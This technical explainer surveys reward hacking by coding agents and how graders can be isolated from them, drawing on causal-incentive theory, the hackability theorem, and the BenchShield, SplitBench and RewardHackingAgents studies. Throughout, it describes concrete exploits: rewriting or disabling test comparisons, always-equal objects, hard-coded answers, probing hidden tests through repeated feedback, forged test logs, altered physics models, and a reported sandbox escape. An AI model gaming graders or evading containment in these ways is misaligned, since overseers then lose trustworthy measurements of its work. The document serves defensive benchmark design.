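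The arrow into Θ₂ disappears when an outside judge does the comparison in a place where no submitted code runs. SplitBench, the framework of Houlamy and colleagues, works this way. The judge sends `[3,1,2]` into the environment and gets a number back. Even if the submission takes over that whole environment, it can influence only O.

A submission in control of E could report 2 without calling `median`. This would be input tampering, because the report would no longer describe what the function returned. But if the submission first sees the list during grading and has no access to the expected answers, it has to compute the median to know what to report. For a task with good hidden tests, falsifying the report is therefore about as hard as doing the work. Falsifying is easier when the agent already knows the answers or when the tests have so few possible results that guessing is worthwhile.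 Hard-coding also remains possible. Hu and colleagues checked their trained models with a stricter evaluator that calls the function directly and compares the returned values as text, and their Qwen models still passed some tasks, mainly by hard-coding test cases.

The missing arrow also depends on the judge treating O as plain data. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly found graders that load the agent's work in a format that can carry executable code. In an outside judge, this would create an arrow from O to Θ₂ and undo the separation. A fail-open rule, which counts a missing value as a pass, lets a submission get a 1 by crashing, along the existing path C → O → R. To fix this, the builder has to change how the judge computes the score from O rather than erase an arrow.

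### What counts as the reward function

So far, we have included the comparison and the test runner in Θ. If we use the narrower boundary mentioned earlier, so that Θ covers only the step from exit code to score, a false exit code is input tampering whether it arises in the workspace or in a shared process.

The boundary can also be much wider. Hu and colleagues write the whole grader as a single map, g = E(s, C), where E is the evaluator, s is the submission, C is the set of test cases and g is the score. This map is fixed because the evaluator starts from the same code for every submission, and an always-equal object is an input for which the map gives 1. If the whole map is the reward function, function tampering is impossible by definition and every hack is gaming.

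The standard theory does not rule this out, because a standard Markov decision process does not mark any part of the state as the reward function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that one cannot identify function tampering in such a model without also knowing which part of the state is the reward function and what the user intends. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call the distinction between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle penalise the effects of tampering like any other bad outcome if the state records them.

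The score g is 1 for both a real solution and a hack, so Hu and colleagues had to add information to tell them apart. They count a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of the three known mechanisms, passes the default evaluator and fails the stricter one. The stricter evaluator stands in for the intended function, which the map does not contain.

Relabelling every hack as gaming changes what the formal claims mean, but not which submissions receive a 1, how easily an agent finds them or what a training procedure reinforces. If the whole map is the reward function and never changes, no agent of any design can have an instrumental goal to influence it. This does not protect against the hacks, because a map that gives 1 to an object that compares equal to everything is misspecified, and the guarantee does not cover misspecified rewards.

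The label can also lead a builder to the wrong repair. Better tests, the usual answer to gaming, don't stop an always-equal object, which passes any number of cases. A builder who treats the comparison as Θ can see that the problem is the arrow from C, and can remove it by comparing plain values elsewhere.

Everitt and colleagues give a reason to prefer this boundary. An implemented reward function takes a definite string of bits, so one can query it with any input. The link from the world to that input is much harder to query because it takes a state of the world. With an outside judge for the median task, the judge's builder can enter the values 2, 2.5 and 5, then 2, 2 and 5, and check both verdicts before any agent starts. But finding out what a submission will return generally means running it.

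This suggests a practical test for the path from C to Θ₂, which is whether the comparison gives the same verdict on the same returned values whichever submission is loaded. The outside judge passes. The shared-process grader fails because one submission can return a wrong value and be rejected, while another can return the same wrong value and avoid rejection by disabling the comparison.

### Removing the ability or the incentive

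A tampering path leads from the agent to Θ₂ and from Θ₂ to what the agent maximises. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) treats these two links separately: the agent cannot influence Θ₂ without the first, and cannot gain by influencing it without the second. Isolation removes the ability to tamper by breaking the first link, while current-reward-function optimization removes the incentive by breaking the second.

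*Agent Incentives* defines an incentive precisely. An agent with an optimal plan has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if its expected utility would change when X took the value it would have had under some other decision, with everything else about the plan kept the same. The paper proves that the path test is exact for a diagram with one decision, so wherever there is a path through X, at least one way of filling in the numbers produces the incentive.

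In the workspace arrangement, the best plan for an agent that cannot write a working `median` is to rewrite the comparison, which earns a 1. If we keep the broken `median` but restore the comparison to what it would have been had the agent left it alone, the score falls to 0, so the plan depends on controlling Θ₂. With an outside judge, restoring the comparison changes nothing, because the agent cannot alter it. A current-reward-function agent evaluates its plans using Θ₁, so restoring the comparison changes Θ₂ but not the value of the plans.

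The two remedies have different weaknesses. With isolation, as with the frozen function on the grid, a standard agent still tampers if the barrier is likely enough to fail. If a failed attempt to tamper earns nothing, tampering with a code grader is worthwhile when the barrier is more likely to fail than the agent is to solve the task honestly. On a task the agent solves 90% of the time, the barrier would have to fail more than 90% of the time, but on a task it solves 2% of the time, a failure rate just above 2% is enough. The barrier therefore has to be most reliable on the hardest tasks in a benchmark.

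An agent with no incentive to tamper can still do so by accident, as when the TI-ignoring agent crossed the rock tile. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare the difference between such side effects and deliberate control to that between safety and security in computing. Requiring a user to type a repository's name before deleting it makes accidental deletion unlikely, but an attacker can type the name too, whereas a secret password protects against both. A coding agent with no interest in its tests might install a newer version of a library and unintentionally change how the tests compare numbers. Isolation prevents this kind of accident as well as deliberate edits.

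Current-reward-function optimization would not fix a shared-process grader, because it protects against changes to the reward function between evaluations but not during one. Suppose the agent's current reward function is a program that loads a submission, runs the tests and returns a score. The agent uses this function to evaluate a possible submission that returns an always-equal object. The function is unaltered when the evaluation starts, but it still returns 1 because the submission changes the comparison while the tests are running.

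Coding agents usually learn from the score the grader returns, which is computed with Θ₂. Someone who builds a grader for such an agent can remove only the agent's ability to tamper with the grader.

### The three assumptions as conditions on a grader

The claims about current-reward-function agents assume that the reward function is private, uninformative and state-based. A builder can check each assumption, and isolation helps meet some of them.

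**Private.** The expected answers and the comparison may affect the task only through the agent's actions. A grader that keeps its answers where the submission runs fails this condition, because the submission can look up the number 2 through the path Θ₁ → E → O instead of computing it. The outside judge keeps the answers private, but it still has to send the test inputs into the environment, which is safe only if an input list does not reveal its expected result.

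In software projects, the tests are also part of the product. Developers run them, and the job can legitimately include changing them. But Houlamy and colleagues found agents that had changed test files to fit their own code. The grader should therefore use its own copy of the tests and let the agent edit the project's copy.

The reward function should be **uninformative**, meaning that knowing it tells the agent nothing more about how the world will respond to its actions. A hidden test suite meets this condition during a single attempt without feedback, since the agent never sees it. Visible tests partly violate it because they show how the surrounding software behaves.

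The assumption does not cover a problem with repeated attempts, which is that feedback reveals the reward function itself. Suppose the agent sees its score R, makes a second attempt A′ and receives a second score R′. The diagram now contains the path R → A′ → C′ → O′ → R′. According to Everitt and colleagues, if every path from a variable to the reward goes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. If only the last score counts, the agent therefore has reason to use its first attempt to learn about the reward function.

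Suppose the feedback on the median task shows which cases passed. The agent could submit functions that always return the same number, trying a different number each time. It would learn that 2 passes one case, 2.5 another and 5 the remaining one. A few more submissions would reveal the length of the list in each case, and the agent could then write a lookup table from length to answer. Repeated feedback would thus reveal enough about the secret tests for the agent to pass them without changing the grader.

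*COBALT* (2026) studies a similar loop, in which models cannot change the tests, only revise their code in response to the results. Some of the tests were deliberately wrong. Even the latest models in the study often adapted their code to the faulty feedback instead of defending correct programs. Freezing the grader does not prevent this, and if the grader is wrong, repeated feedback spreads its error into the code.

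If the grader reuses a container, repeated attempts can also add an arrow from C to the next environment, E′. Using a fresh environment for each attempt removes this arrow but not the feedback from the score. Withholding the score from the agent removes that feedback within an episode, but the loop persists during training because the training procedure still uses the score to change how the agent acts next time.

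The score must be **state-based**, meaning that it depends on how the submission behaves and not on the condition of the grader. A score defined as the share of existing tests that pass breaks this rule. If `median` passes one of three tests, deleting the two failing tests raises the share from 33% to 100%. Even a current-reward-function agent would approve of the deletion, because its present function measures the share of tests that will pass. Requiring every case on a fixed list to pass removes the problem, provided that a skipped or missing case counts as a failure.

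The outside judge can thus satisfy all three assumptions for a single attempt if its answers stay secret and its rule refers to a fixed list of cases. The agent then could not raise its score by tampering with Θ₂, but the path through O has to stay open for honest work.

### The hackability theorem

Skalse and colleagues prove a result about what can happen along this remaining path. They compare two reward functions, one that represents what people want and a proxy that the agent is trained on. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of policy π under the intended function and J₂(π) its expected total under the proxy. The two functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if that set contains policies π and π′ such that

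J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, the proxy prefers π although π′ is better.

Suppose the intended reward for the median task is 1 for a function that works on every list and 0 otherwise, and the proxy is a perfectly isolated grader with the three hidden cases. Suppose also that there are three policies, each of which always submits the same code. The first submits a working function and earns 1 from both rewards. The second submits a lookup table that happens to contain the three cases, and earns 0 from the intended reward and 1 from the grader. The third submits a broken function and earns 0 from both. The grader gives the working function and the lookup table the same score, but it never ranks two of these policies in the wrong order, so the intended reward and the proxy are unhackable relative to this set.

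Adding a policy that randomly submits a working function 60% of the time and a broken one otherwise makes the pair of reward functions hackable. This policy's expected reward is 0.6 under both the grader and the intended reward function. The lookup table gets a higher reward of 1 from the grader, but its intended reward is 0.

Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It applies to any environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two, when reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and neither gives every policy in it the same value, they rank those policies identically. Any proxy that distinguishes between policies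 is therefore hackable if it ranks them even slightly differently from the intended function.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less if future rewards are discounted. On an open set of policies, these frequencies can shift a little in every direction. Unless the expected totals for the two reward functions rise fastest in the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other. The theorem holds however actions change the state, so it still applies when the grader is isolated.

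The theorem still applies if we consider only the policies whose expected reward is within some positive margin of the best possible, or only the nearly deterministic policies, because both sets contain open sets.

For a finite set of policies, however, Theorem 2 states that every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that is neither constant across the set nor equivalent to that function. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit frequencies not all lie on one line, a condition missing from the original statement. When the frequencies do lie on one line, each reward function's total is either constant or rises in one direction along it, so any two non-constant reward functions rank the policies either identically or in opposite order. Even with this correction, the theorem guarantees only that some suitable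 proxy exists, not that a given test suite is one.

The theorem does not automatically cover the policies that a particular language model can represent. A network has far fewer adjustable weights than there are action probabilities across all possible texts, so its policies do not fill an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that only some infinite policy sets without an open subset allow unhackable pairs. This possibility offers little reassurance about the median grader, where two policies were enough for a reversal.

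Hackability is also a strict standard, since it counts any reversal, even one between policies that training would never produce. Skalse and colleagues stress that it is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it also doesn't show whether the policy that training does produce performs well or badly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, its repaired proxy and the true reward are unhackable relative to just two policies, a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the repaired proxy.

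Better tests can also make the reversals less important without eliminating them. If the median grader drew many new lists for each attempt, a lookup table might pass only 1% of the time. The pair would still be hackable, but the lookup table would outscore only policies that produce a working function less than 1% of the time.

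## Moving the grader out of the agent's environment

Better tests make the grader match the intended task more closely, but they don't help if the agent can read or rewrite them. A builder can block this access in several ways, from hiding the test files to grading on another machine. Zheng and colleagues compared six such measures in September 2026, using a formal model of a benchmark run and a collection of recorded exploits.

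### BenchShield's model of a run

The core of BenchShield is a small model in TLA+, a language for describing how a system can move from one state to the next. The model covers a run from set-up to the release of results and groups resources by who controls them. Its state records the current stage and what has happened so far, such as which protected files the agent has seen and what has crossed the handoff.

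Zheng and colleagues derived seven dimensions of integrity from known failures. They grouped failures together only if the failures broke the same boundary and required the same evidence and repair. The last column of the table relates each dimension to the diagram of the median task.

| Dimension | What has to hold | Part of the median diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent does not see protected material such as hidden tests | No arrow Θ₁ → A |
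| Authority | The agent does not control anything that belongs to grading | No arrow from A or C to Θ₂ |
| Handoff | The agent's work enters grading only through the declared channel | No arrow A → E |
| Reward provenance | The recorded score comes from the grader's own output | R depends on the agent only through O |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and skipped tests do not count as passes | The rule that turns O into R |
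| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files do not reveal secrets or affect later runs | The arrows R → A′ and C → E′ |
| Semantic adequacy | An accepted result means that the agent did the intended task | Whether A → C → O → R measures the right thing |

A program called TLC checks the first six dimensions by working through every state the finite model can reach. It does not check semantic adequacy, which the model only records as a question for review. With the weaknesses switched off, TLC must find no state that breaks a rule. It must also find at least one honest run that reaches a score, because a model that allowed no submissions would also break no rules. When the researchers switch on a weakness, such as writable tests, TLC should produce a run that exploits it.

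These checks validate the model, but they don't show that a real container behaves like it. If a task's settings describe a folder as read-only but the agent can write to it, TLC's result still holds for the model but does not protect the task. The model also treats a submitted file as a single object, so it cannot represent harmful content inside a permitted file. It classes the web and the task's own mail or chat database as public, so an agent that finds the answers there breaks none of the model's rules.

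### What each measure cuts

To test the measures against real exploits, Zheng and colleagues started from more than 31,000 public runs of three benchmarks, SkillsBench, ClawsBench and Terminal-Bench 3. They selected 456 runs with complete records, and three annotators reviewed each one. The annotators found reward hacking in 314 runs (69%), with 419 separate episodes. The collection includes exploits that people deliberately elicited, so the 69% figure is not an estimate of how often agents cheat.

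The exploits affect 178 task packages, each made up of the files and settings that define one version of a task. Of these, 146 are versions of at most 58 Terminal-Bench 3 tasks, so the results depend heavily on one benchmark. For each measure, the researchers identified the episodes it alone would have made impossible. They counted a package as closed on a dimension only if the measure removed every episode involving that dimension.

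The builder can keep the grader's files away from the agent until grading starts, as Harbor does by default. This cuts the path Θ₁ → A, by which the agent learns the answers while it works. Hiding files prevented most of the leaks that a separate grader environment prevented, so most leaks came from files left in the agent's environment. Answers can also leak from outside the test folder. Houlamy and colleagues cite a model that copied reference solutions from a project's version history. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of open-ended engineering tasks, prevents this by giving the agent no history beyond the version it starts from.

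Mounting the task's files read-only removes the direct arrow A → Θ₂. This closed about a third of the packages exposed on authority. In the others, agents changed software packages or search paths that the tests relied on, wrote through a running service, or put the change into the submission.

The agent can run as an unprivileged user, without administrator rights, which stops it from reading or writing files that its account has no permission for. This removed the exposure in roughly half of the packages exposed on observation and on authority. Harbor lets task authors name one user for the agent and another for the grader. In *Sandboxing*, a guide to the evaluation framework Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute warns against relying on such an account to contain an adversarial model, since a capable model may gain administrator rights inside its container.

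The grader's own privileges can also defeat this measure. If the agent leaves behind a link to a protected file and a grader with full rights opens it, the grader may read something the agent could not. UK AISI therefore tells developers to read files on the agent's behalf with the agent's permissions.

Another of the six measures limits the system calls a process can make. It removed only 2% of the routes, because few of the recorded exploits involved the container infrastructure. One of those few exploits used a sandbox management service that did not appear in any task file, so reviewing the task alone could not have revealed it.

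**A separate grader environment** had by far the largest effect of the six measures. It closed 82–95% of the packages exposed on each of the first four dimensions (observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance), and was the only measure to remove any routes on handoff, reward provenance, or release and reset. It cuts both A → E and A → Θ₂. In the formal model, it blocks all violations of observation, handoff and reward provenance, and all violations of authority except those involving control over the network. Some packages remain open even on the fully blocked dimensions, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to the coarseness of the model.

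The Lean submission that switched off its own proof check showed that the arrow C → Θ₂ remains. In another task from the corpus, the submitted program was supposed to generate movements for a walking robot. While the grader ran it, the program reduced the masses in the grader's physics model almost to zero, so that nearly any movement would pass. The agent had edited only its own files while working, so a log of its actions would not show it changing the physics model.

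Files from the agent's environment can still affect grading in a separate one. DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software projects, uses Harbor's separate mode but applies the agent's whole patch before running the tests. As Houlamy and colleagues point out, any file the patch adds is therefore present during grading. Their framework, SplitBench, compares files in the folders meant for the agent's work with the originals and passes on only the changes. For one DeepSWE task, this excludes the project's test files and build cache. The step that collects the files runs without a network connection and executes nothing from the workspace.

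Limiting what is passed to the grader can also exclude honest work. Harbor's separate mode does not carry over running processes, and the agent must save everything the grader needs to a declared path. If a task asks for a working web server, the task author must have the agent save whatever is needed to restart it. Prime Intellect, an AI company whose software runs Harbor tasks, limits the handed-over files to 32 MiB by default, and task authors need to raise that limit for tasks that produce trained models.

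**Stopping leftover processes.** A program that the agent starts may still be running after the agent's turn ends. In a shared container, it could read or change the tests as soon as they arrive, so copying them in late isn't enough. For separate grading, Prime Intellect stops the agent's main container before the grader starts, which cuts the part of A → E that runs through live processes. Zheng and colleagues did not measure this step by itself. They tested a fresh environment for each attempt, which guards against files carried over from earlier attempts but removed none of the recorded routes.

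Blocking outside connections removed only another 2% of the routes, since most of the recorded exploits were local. It can still matter on a particular task, because hidden answers are often public elsewhere. Inspect's generated configuration disables network access, but a task author who supplies a custom configuration replaces that setting and may restore internet access without noticing. The setting also applies only inside the container. UK AISI notes that a web-search tool running outside it still works.

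A list of permitted websites gives weaker protection than blocking all network access. Houlamy and colleagues point out that such a list controls which services the agent can reach but not what it does there, so the agent could store notes on a permitted service for a later run. The grader's environment also needs network limits, because submitted code could otherwise send out hidden test inputs as it runs.

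Running a submission in a clean environment is useful even when the agent doesn't cheat, because it shows whether the submission is complete. In PaperBench, agents try to reproduce research papers and must supply a script that reruns their experiments. According to UK AISI's *PaperBench Scoring Design*, running that script where the agent worked could hide mistakes, because the script might depend on packages the agent had installed or files outside the submission.

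Zheng and colleagues' percentages come from analysing past exploits, not from rerunning agents under each measure, so they don't account for agents that might have tried another route when they found one closed. But closing one route can also stop an exploit that relies on a different weakness later. In 34 episodes, the agent first controlled part of the grading set-up or got something undeclared through the handoff, and the grader then treated a failure as a pass. Isolation can stop such exploits at the first step without changing how the grader handles failures.

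### An experiment with locked evaluators

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) ran agents under different protections. The agents had to improve machine-learning models that predict credit risk, classify small images or classify sentences by sentiment. Each workspace contained a training script, an evaluation script that reported the score, and the test data. An agent could cheat by editing the evaluation script or by letting the training script read the test data.

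The researchers compared four arrangements. The first left both routes open. The second computed the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code kept outside the workspace. The third denied the training script access to the test data, and the fourth combined the two protections. The agents used two small open models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 7 billion.

A scripted attacker tried to tamper with the evaluation code and to read the test data in 120 episodes per model and arrangement. With no protection, both attacks worked every time. Locking the evaluation code stopped only the tampering, and denying access to the test data stopped only the reading. Combining the two protections stopped both attacks in all 120 episodes for each model. This supports treating observation and authority as separate dimensions, since protecting one did not protect the other.

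Atinafu and Cohen also ran 240 episodes per model and arrangement in which agents had ordinary instructions to improve the score. The agents successfully tampered with the evaluation code in half of the episodes when it was open and in none when it was locked. The researchers logged no attempts to read the test data during training, though their logging can miss reads by other programs that the training script starts.

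The drop to zero is expected, because in the locked arrangements the system sets the reported score equal to the one from the clean copy, which edits to the agent's copy cannot change. It confirms that the lock works as designed, but does not test a grader that has to run hostile code. The 50% rate pools two agent set-ups with equal numbers of episodes, so it would be the same if one always edited the evaluator and the other never did. Both models are also far weaker than current coding agents.

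Locking the evaluation code increased the median running time by about 25–31% for agents with ordinary instructions. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the full set of protections added only about 2%.

### What isolation leaves to the grader's judgement

None of the measures Zheng and colleagues tested improved failure handling or semantic adequacy in either the model or the corpus. Isolation limits access to the grader, whereas these two dimensions depend on how the grader turns the results it receives into a verdict.

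Suppose a fail-open median grader gives a 1 unless the test report contains a failed comparison. A submission that crashes and leaves an empty report then gets a 1, no matter which machine the grader runs on. The builder can fix this by changing the rule to require three recorded matches.

Counting every failure as a wrong answer would be unfair, because some failures are not the submission's fault. UK AISI's guide to extending Inspect separates a program that ran out of time from a container service that stopped responding, so a scorer can count the first as a wrong answer and leave the second out of the results. SplitBench similarly counts errors inside the environment that runs the submission against the submission, but treats an infrastructure failure as an invalid attempt, never as a pass. If the builder repeats invalid attempts, a submission must not be able to cause them at will, or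 it could gain extra tries whenever it was about to fail.

Missing output can also go unnoticed. By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 MB of each output stream from a command, and can still report that the command succeeded. A scorer that searches the output for failures will miss any in the discarded part. UK AISI recommends writing long results to a file, because reading a file over the size limit raises an error.

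Semantic adequacy is harder to repair, because the grader may receive a valid result from an agent that did not do the task. One Terminal-Bench 3 task asks agents to work out which billing records belong to the same customer. In one accepted run, the agent built a method for matching the supplied records, while in another it downloaded the hidden labels from the task's public code repository and converted them to the required format. Each time, the agent submitted the right kind of file through the declared handoff and received full marks. A network block could have prevented the download, but the submitted file doesn't show whether the agent inferred the groups or copied them.

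BenchShield therefore adds language-model auditors, each examining the evidence for one question. In a test on 144 runs, the system abstained on 18 and was right on 121 of the other 126, or 96%. It never certified a run with an exploit as clean, but it classified two such runs as ones in which the agent had not used the task's known weakness. The other three errors were honest runs that it flagged as exploits.

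A model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the score did much worse. Its accuracy was 36% on a sample of 40 runs, while guessing between two labels would be right about half the time. A builder who wants to detect cheating afterwards therefore has reason to record what crossed the handoff and where the score came from. The full analysis costs $5–10 per run, but checking only the first six dimensions needs no language model and takes under two minutes.

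### Where current frameworks draw the boundary

Where a framework runs the submission and where the verdict comes from both matter, and these can be different places. The table is based on the review by Houlamy and colleagues.

| Framework | Where the submission runs | Where the verdict comes from | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Usually the sandbox where the agent worked | A scorer in the evaluation process, outside the sandbox | The scorer's measurements depend on files and tools the agent left |
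| Harbor, shared mode | The agent's container | Tests in the same container | The tests also depend on those files and tools |
| Harbor, separate mode | The grader's container | Tests in the same container | Submitted code runs beside the comparison |
| SWE-bench harness | A fresh container | The log of the test run | Submitted code can print false results into the log |
| METR Task Standard | The agent's container | Scoring code in that container, under another user | Measurements come from an environment the agent changed |

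Harbor's separate mode and Inspect protect different parts of the grader. An Inspect scorer can keep the expected answers and the comparison outside the sandbox, which protects Θ₂, but it often collects its observations from an environment the agent has altered. Harbor's separate mode provides a clean environment, but the tests and the submitted code share it. An Inspect scorer could provide both protections by running the submission in a second, clean sandbox, much as UK AISI plans to do for PaperBench.

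The SWE-bench harness also starts from a fresh container, but it relies on a log that the submission can influence. A submission can print lines that look like passing tests, a possibility noted in the harness's code. The harness catches these lines only if the test command also exits with an error, so it accepts the false results if the submission controls the exit code too.

Some new benchmarks still run the grader in the agent's environment. In sudo L7, another language model reads the transcript, runs the code and judges it against a list of criteria. Heiner and colleagues copy those criteria into the environment only after the agent's turn, and let the agent and grader connect only to the services that run their models. They also record signs of tampering and show the grading model the agent's changes next to the test output, so that it can detect an altered test suite. These safeguards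 help to detect tampering, but the grader still runs its checks in a container that the agent has changed.

### Whether isolation can keep up with capability

All these designs depend on containers or virtual machines to enforce their configured boundaries. Everitt and colleagues do not expect such barriers to hold indefinitely. They argue that any non-trivial real-world task needs a complex mechanism to decide whether the agent has completed it, and that the agent may be able to influence this mechanism. They therefore prefer to remove the agent's incentive to tamper.

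Houlamy and colleagues trust the isolation software to enforce its configured boundaries. They acknowledge that agents have broken such boundaries before, but assume that developers will patch the flaws, partly with help from AI systems that look for them. SplitBench's guarantees therefore exclude unknown flaws in the isolation software, but they do cover mistakes in how SplitBench configures it, such as excessive privileges or a missing network rule. Zheng and colleagues likewise trust the operating system and the container software.

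UK AISI leaves more of this to whoever runs the evaluation. Inspect checks that Docker, the container software, supports the features it needs, but not whether it has the latest security updates, so operators have to install those themselves. UK AISI also recommends choosing protections based on the risks of each evaluation, so a typical task and a test of hacking ability can use different sandboxes. It recommends involving senior staff in the decision.

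Houlamy and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their containment in July 2026. The escape is evidence against treating a boundary as permanent, but it does not show that patched sandboxes are useless for grading ordinary code. Everitt and colleagues consider agents of arbitrary capability, whereas a builder has to decide whether a particular sandbox is good enough for the agents being tested now.

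The main open question is whether increasing capability helps attackers more than defenders. Defenders can use the same models to study the isolation software, and can study it for longer than a single attempt lasts, but an agent needs only one serious flaw that they missed. More capable agents also have less need to cheat on tasks they can solve, because under the rule given earlier, an attack is worthwhile only if it is more likely to succeed than honest work.

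For example, suppose a new model raises an agent's success rate on a typical task from 20% to 80%, and its chance of breaking the barrier from 1% to 5%. Honest work is still the better choice on that task, by a wider margin than before. But on a very hard task that the agent still solves only 2% of the time, attacking the barrier becomes the better choice. Isolation can therefore become less reliable on the hardest tasks while still working well on most of the benchmark.

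Most of the exploits in Zheng and colleagues' corpus did not require the agent to break out of a container. A builder who still grades in the agent's environment will therefore gain more from moving the grader and restricting the handoff than from stronger isolation software. But those agents often had easier exploits available, so the corpus does not show how hard they would have attacked the container if it had been the only barrier left. Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench so that small virtual machines could replace Docker containers without changing the rest of the system, which would let a builder strengthen the barrier later.

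## Running submitted code without trusting its report

Small virtual machines would strengthen SplitBench's barrier but stop few of the known attacks on graders, because, as Houlamy and colleagues point out, those attacks use access the benchmark itself grants. They cite BenchJack, an automated auditor that still found working exploits in Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified after a round of repairs. Its developers blamed the benchmarks' design and called for a redesign instead of more patches.

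### The same problem in programming contests

Programming contests have long had to run code from people with a reason to cheat. *Security of Programming Contest Systems* (Forišek, 2006) proposed designing contest software like any other secure system. *Security of Grading Systems* (Mareš, 2021) describes what went wrong at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students. Since 2010, contestants there have written functions that the grader calls, instead of complete programs that read and write files.

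In Mareš's example, the grader picks a secret whole number from 0 to 1,000,000. The contestant's function must find it with at most 20 questions of the form "Is the number less than x?" Twenty are enough because each answer can halve the range and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The grader answers and counts the questions, compares the final guess with the secret number, and signals the verdict through its exit code.

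The submission and the grader run in one process, so the submission can reach the grader's memory. It could read the secret number, which would be a leak, or reset the count, which would be function tampering. It can also save a copy of the grader's whole state, ask extra questions and then restore the saved state, all without finding the count. The organisers gave the grader's internal functions cryptic names and made its output begin with a secret string that a forger would have to reproduce, but some contestants still cheated successfully. Mareš considers further repairs of this kind futile, because two programs inside one process cannot maintain a proper security boundary.

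Mareš recommends checking correctness outside the sandbox after the submission has stopped. If the task needs a dialogue, as the guessing game does, the grader can run as a separate process and exchange messages with the submission. The submission can still send any number as its final guess, but it can no longer access the secret number, the count or the comparison. Exchanging messages this way may be too slow if the dialogue has very many of them. For such tasks, Mareš suggests a block of shared memory from which the grader copies each message before checking it, and adds that this needs further study.

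A coding agent submits a changed software project rather than the single program submitted in a contest. The project's own tests usually load its code and compare the results in the same process. To apply the contest remedy, someone has to rewrite those tests so that the comparison happens outside the process that runs the submitted code.

### One task through SplitBench

SplitBench does this for existing benchmarks. Its design, split verification, is the outside-judge arrangement from the diagram of the median task. (Houlamy and colleagues call the judge the Oracle.)

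Their running example is a DeepSWE task about ABS, a small scripting language. The agent has to extend the ABS interpreter, the program that runs ABS code, so that a slice can skip characters. For instance, `"abcdef"[::2]` should take every second letter and return `"ace"`. In the original benchmark, one test file holds the inputs, the expected values and the comparisons, and it runs in the same environment as the agent's code. SplitBench grades the task as follows:

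1. After the agent's environment has stopped, SplitBench lists the files the agent changed in the interpreter's source folder, with a fingerprint of each file's contents. It checks the list against limits on the number and size of files. Because the environment that reads these files might itself fall under the agent's control, SplitBench does this check outside it.
2. SplitBench copies the changed files onto a fresh copy of the task's original environment, builds the interpreter once and saves the result as a snapshot.
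3. A new environment starts from the snapshot, and the judge sends it a challenge. This is a list of expressions such as `"abcdef"[::2]`, without their results.
4. A small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each expression and returns the type and value of what came out, such as a string containing `ace`. The adapter holds no expected answers and compares nothing.
5. SplitBench accepts this observation only as plain data within a size limit, containing only the fields the task has declared.
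6. Outside the environment, the judge compares each value with the expected one. The string has to be exactly `ace`. For `"abcdef"[::0]`, the right result is an error message that begins with "slice step cannot be 0".
7. SplitBench destroys the environment and starts another from the snapshot for the next case.

The full conversion covers 12 original tests with 109 inputs, grouped into four cases. The judge's code for this task is 259 lines long, and the adapter is about 300.

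Because the expected answers and the comparison stay out of reach, an agent can know everything about the grading except the hidden data and, when the original tests draw their inputs at random, the random seed that determines them. The agent also gets no feedback, since even innocent-looking feedback can reveal secret inputs. Mareš shows that if a contest reports time and memory use for each test, a submission can encode about 13 bits of information about each secret input in those two numbers.

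Mareš warns that a submission can also obtain files during the build, since the compiler can copy any file it can read into the finished program. SplitBench builds the interpreter before it releases any challenge, so the compiler has no test inputs to copy.

Each case runs in a new environment because of a Terminal-Bench task that requires one file to work as both a Python program and a C program. The original tests run the file as Python first, then run the compiled C program in the same environment, so the Python code can replace the compiled program with one that prints the right answer. SplitBench prevents this by running the two in separate environments.

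The judge has to treat every observation as hostile, even when it is only data. In one early conversion, the judge used a number from the observation to decide how much memory to set aside, so a submission could exhaust the host's memory by reporting a huge number. Every judge now runs in its own process with limits on time and memory. If the judge crashes or hangs on an observation, the case fails, like any other failure the submission could have caused.

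Houlamy and colleagues set limits on the guarantees in advance. Besides the isolation software, they trust that the benchmark's specification is correct and its acceptance rules are sound. They exclude leaks through hardware timing, answers that the benchmark has already published, and tests that accept unfinished work. They also trust SplitBench's own components, but attacks on those components still count, so the memory problem was a real flaw.

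### What converts, and at what price

Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1 using pairs of agents running Claude Opus 5.5. In each pair, one agent rewrote a task's grading while keeping the original cases and assertions, and the other looked for ways to break the result until it had no more objections. The agents converted 68 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and 112 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, or 180 of 202 in total.

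The median conversion took just under two hours and would have cost about $10 at public prices. The whole set comes to about $3,000, excluding the coordinating agents and any rework after a change of rules. A builder should budget for the second agent, because it objected to 173 of the 180 conversions before approving them. In 67 tasks, at least one objection concerned security.

Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, 14 need something that SplitBench's design rules out:

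- Five need special privileges or access to system folders.
- Four set a speed target. A submission that controls its environment could falsify any time measured there.
- Three ask for a running process, such as a server, which cannot pass through a handoff made of files.
- Two leave their result outside any folder that SplitBench could capture.

The other eight failed for practical reasons, such as the size of the task or a reference solution that did not pass its own tests. Some running systems can be saved as files if the task author plans for it. Terminal-Bench 3.0 accepts database snapshots and virtual machine images as submissions, although a grader then has to start the saved systems.

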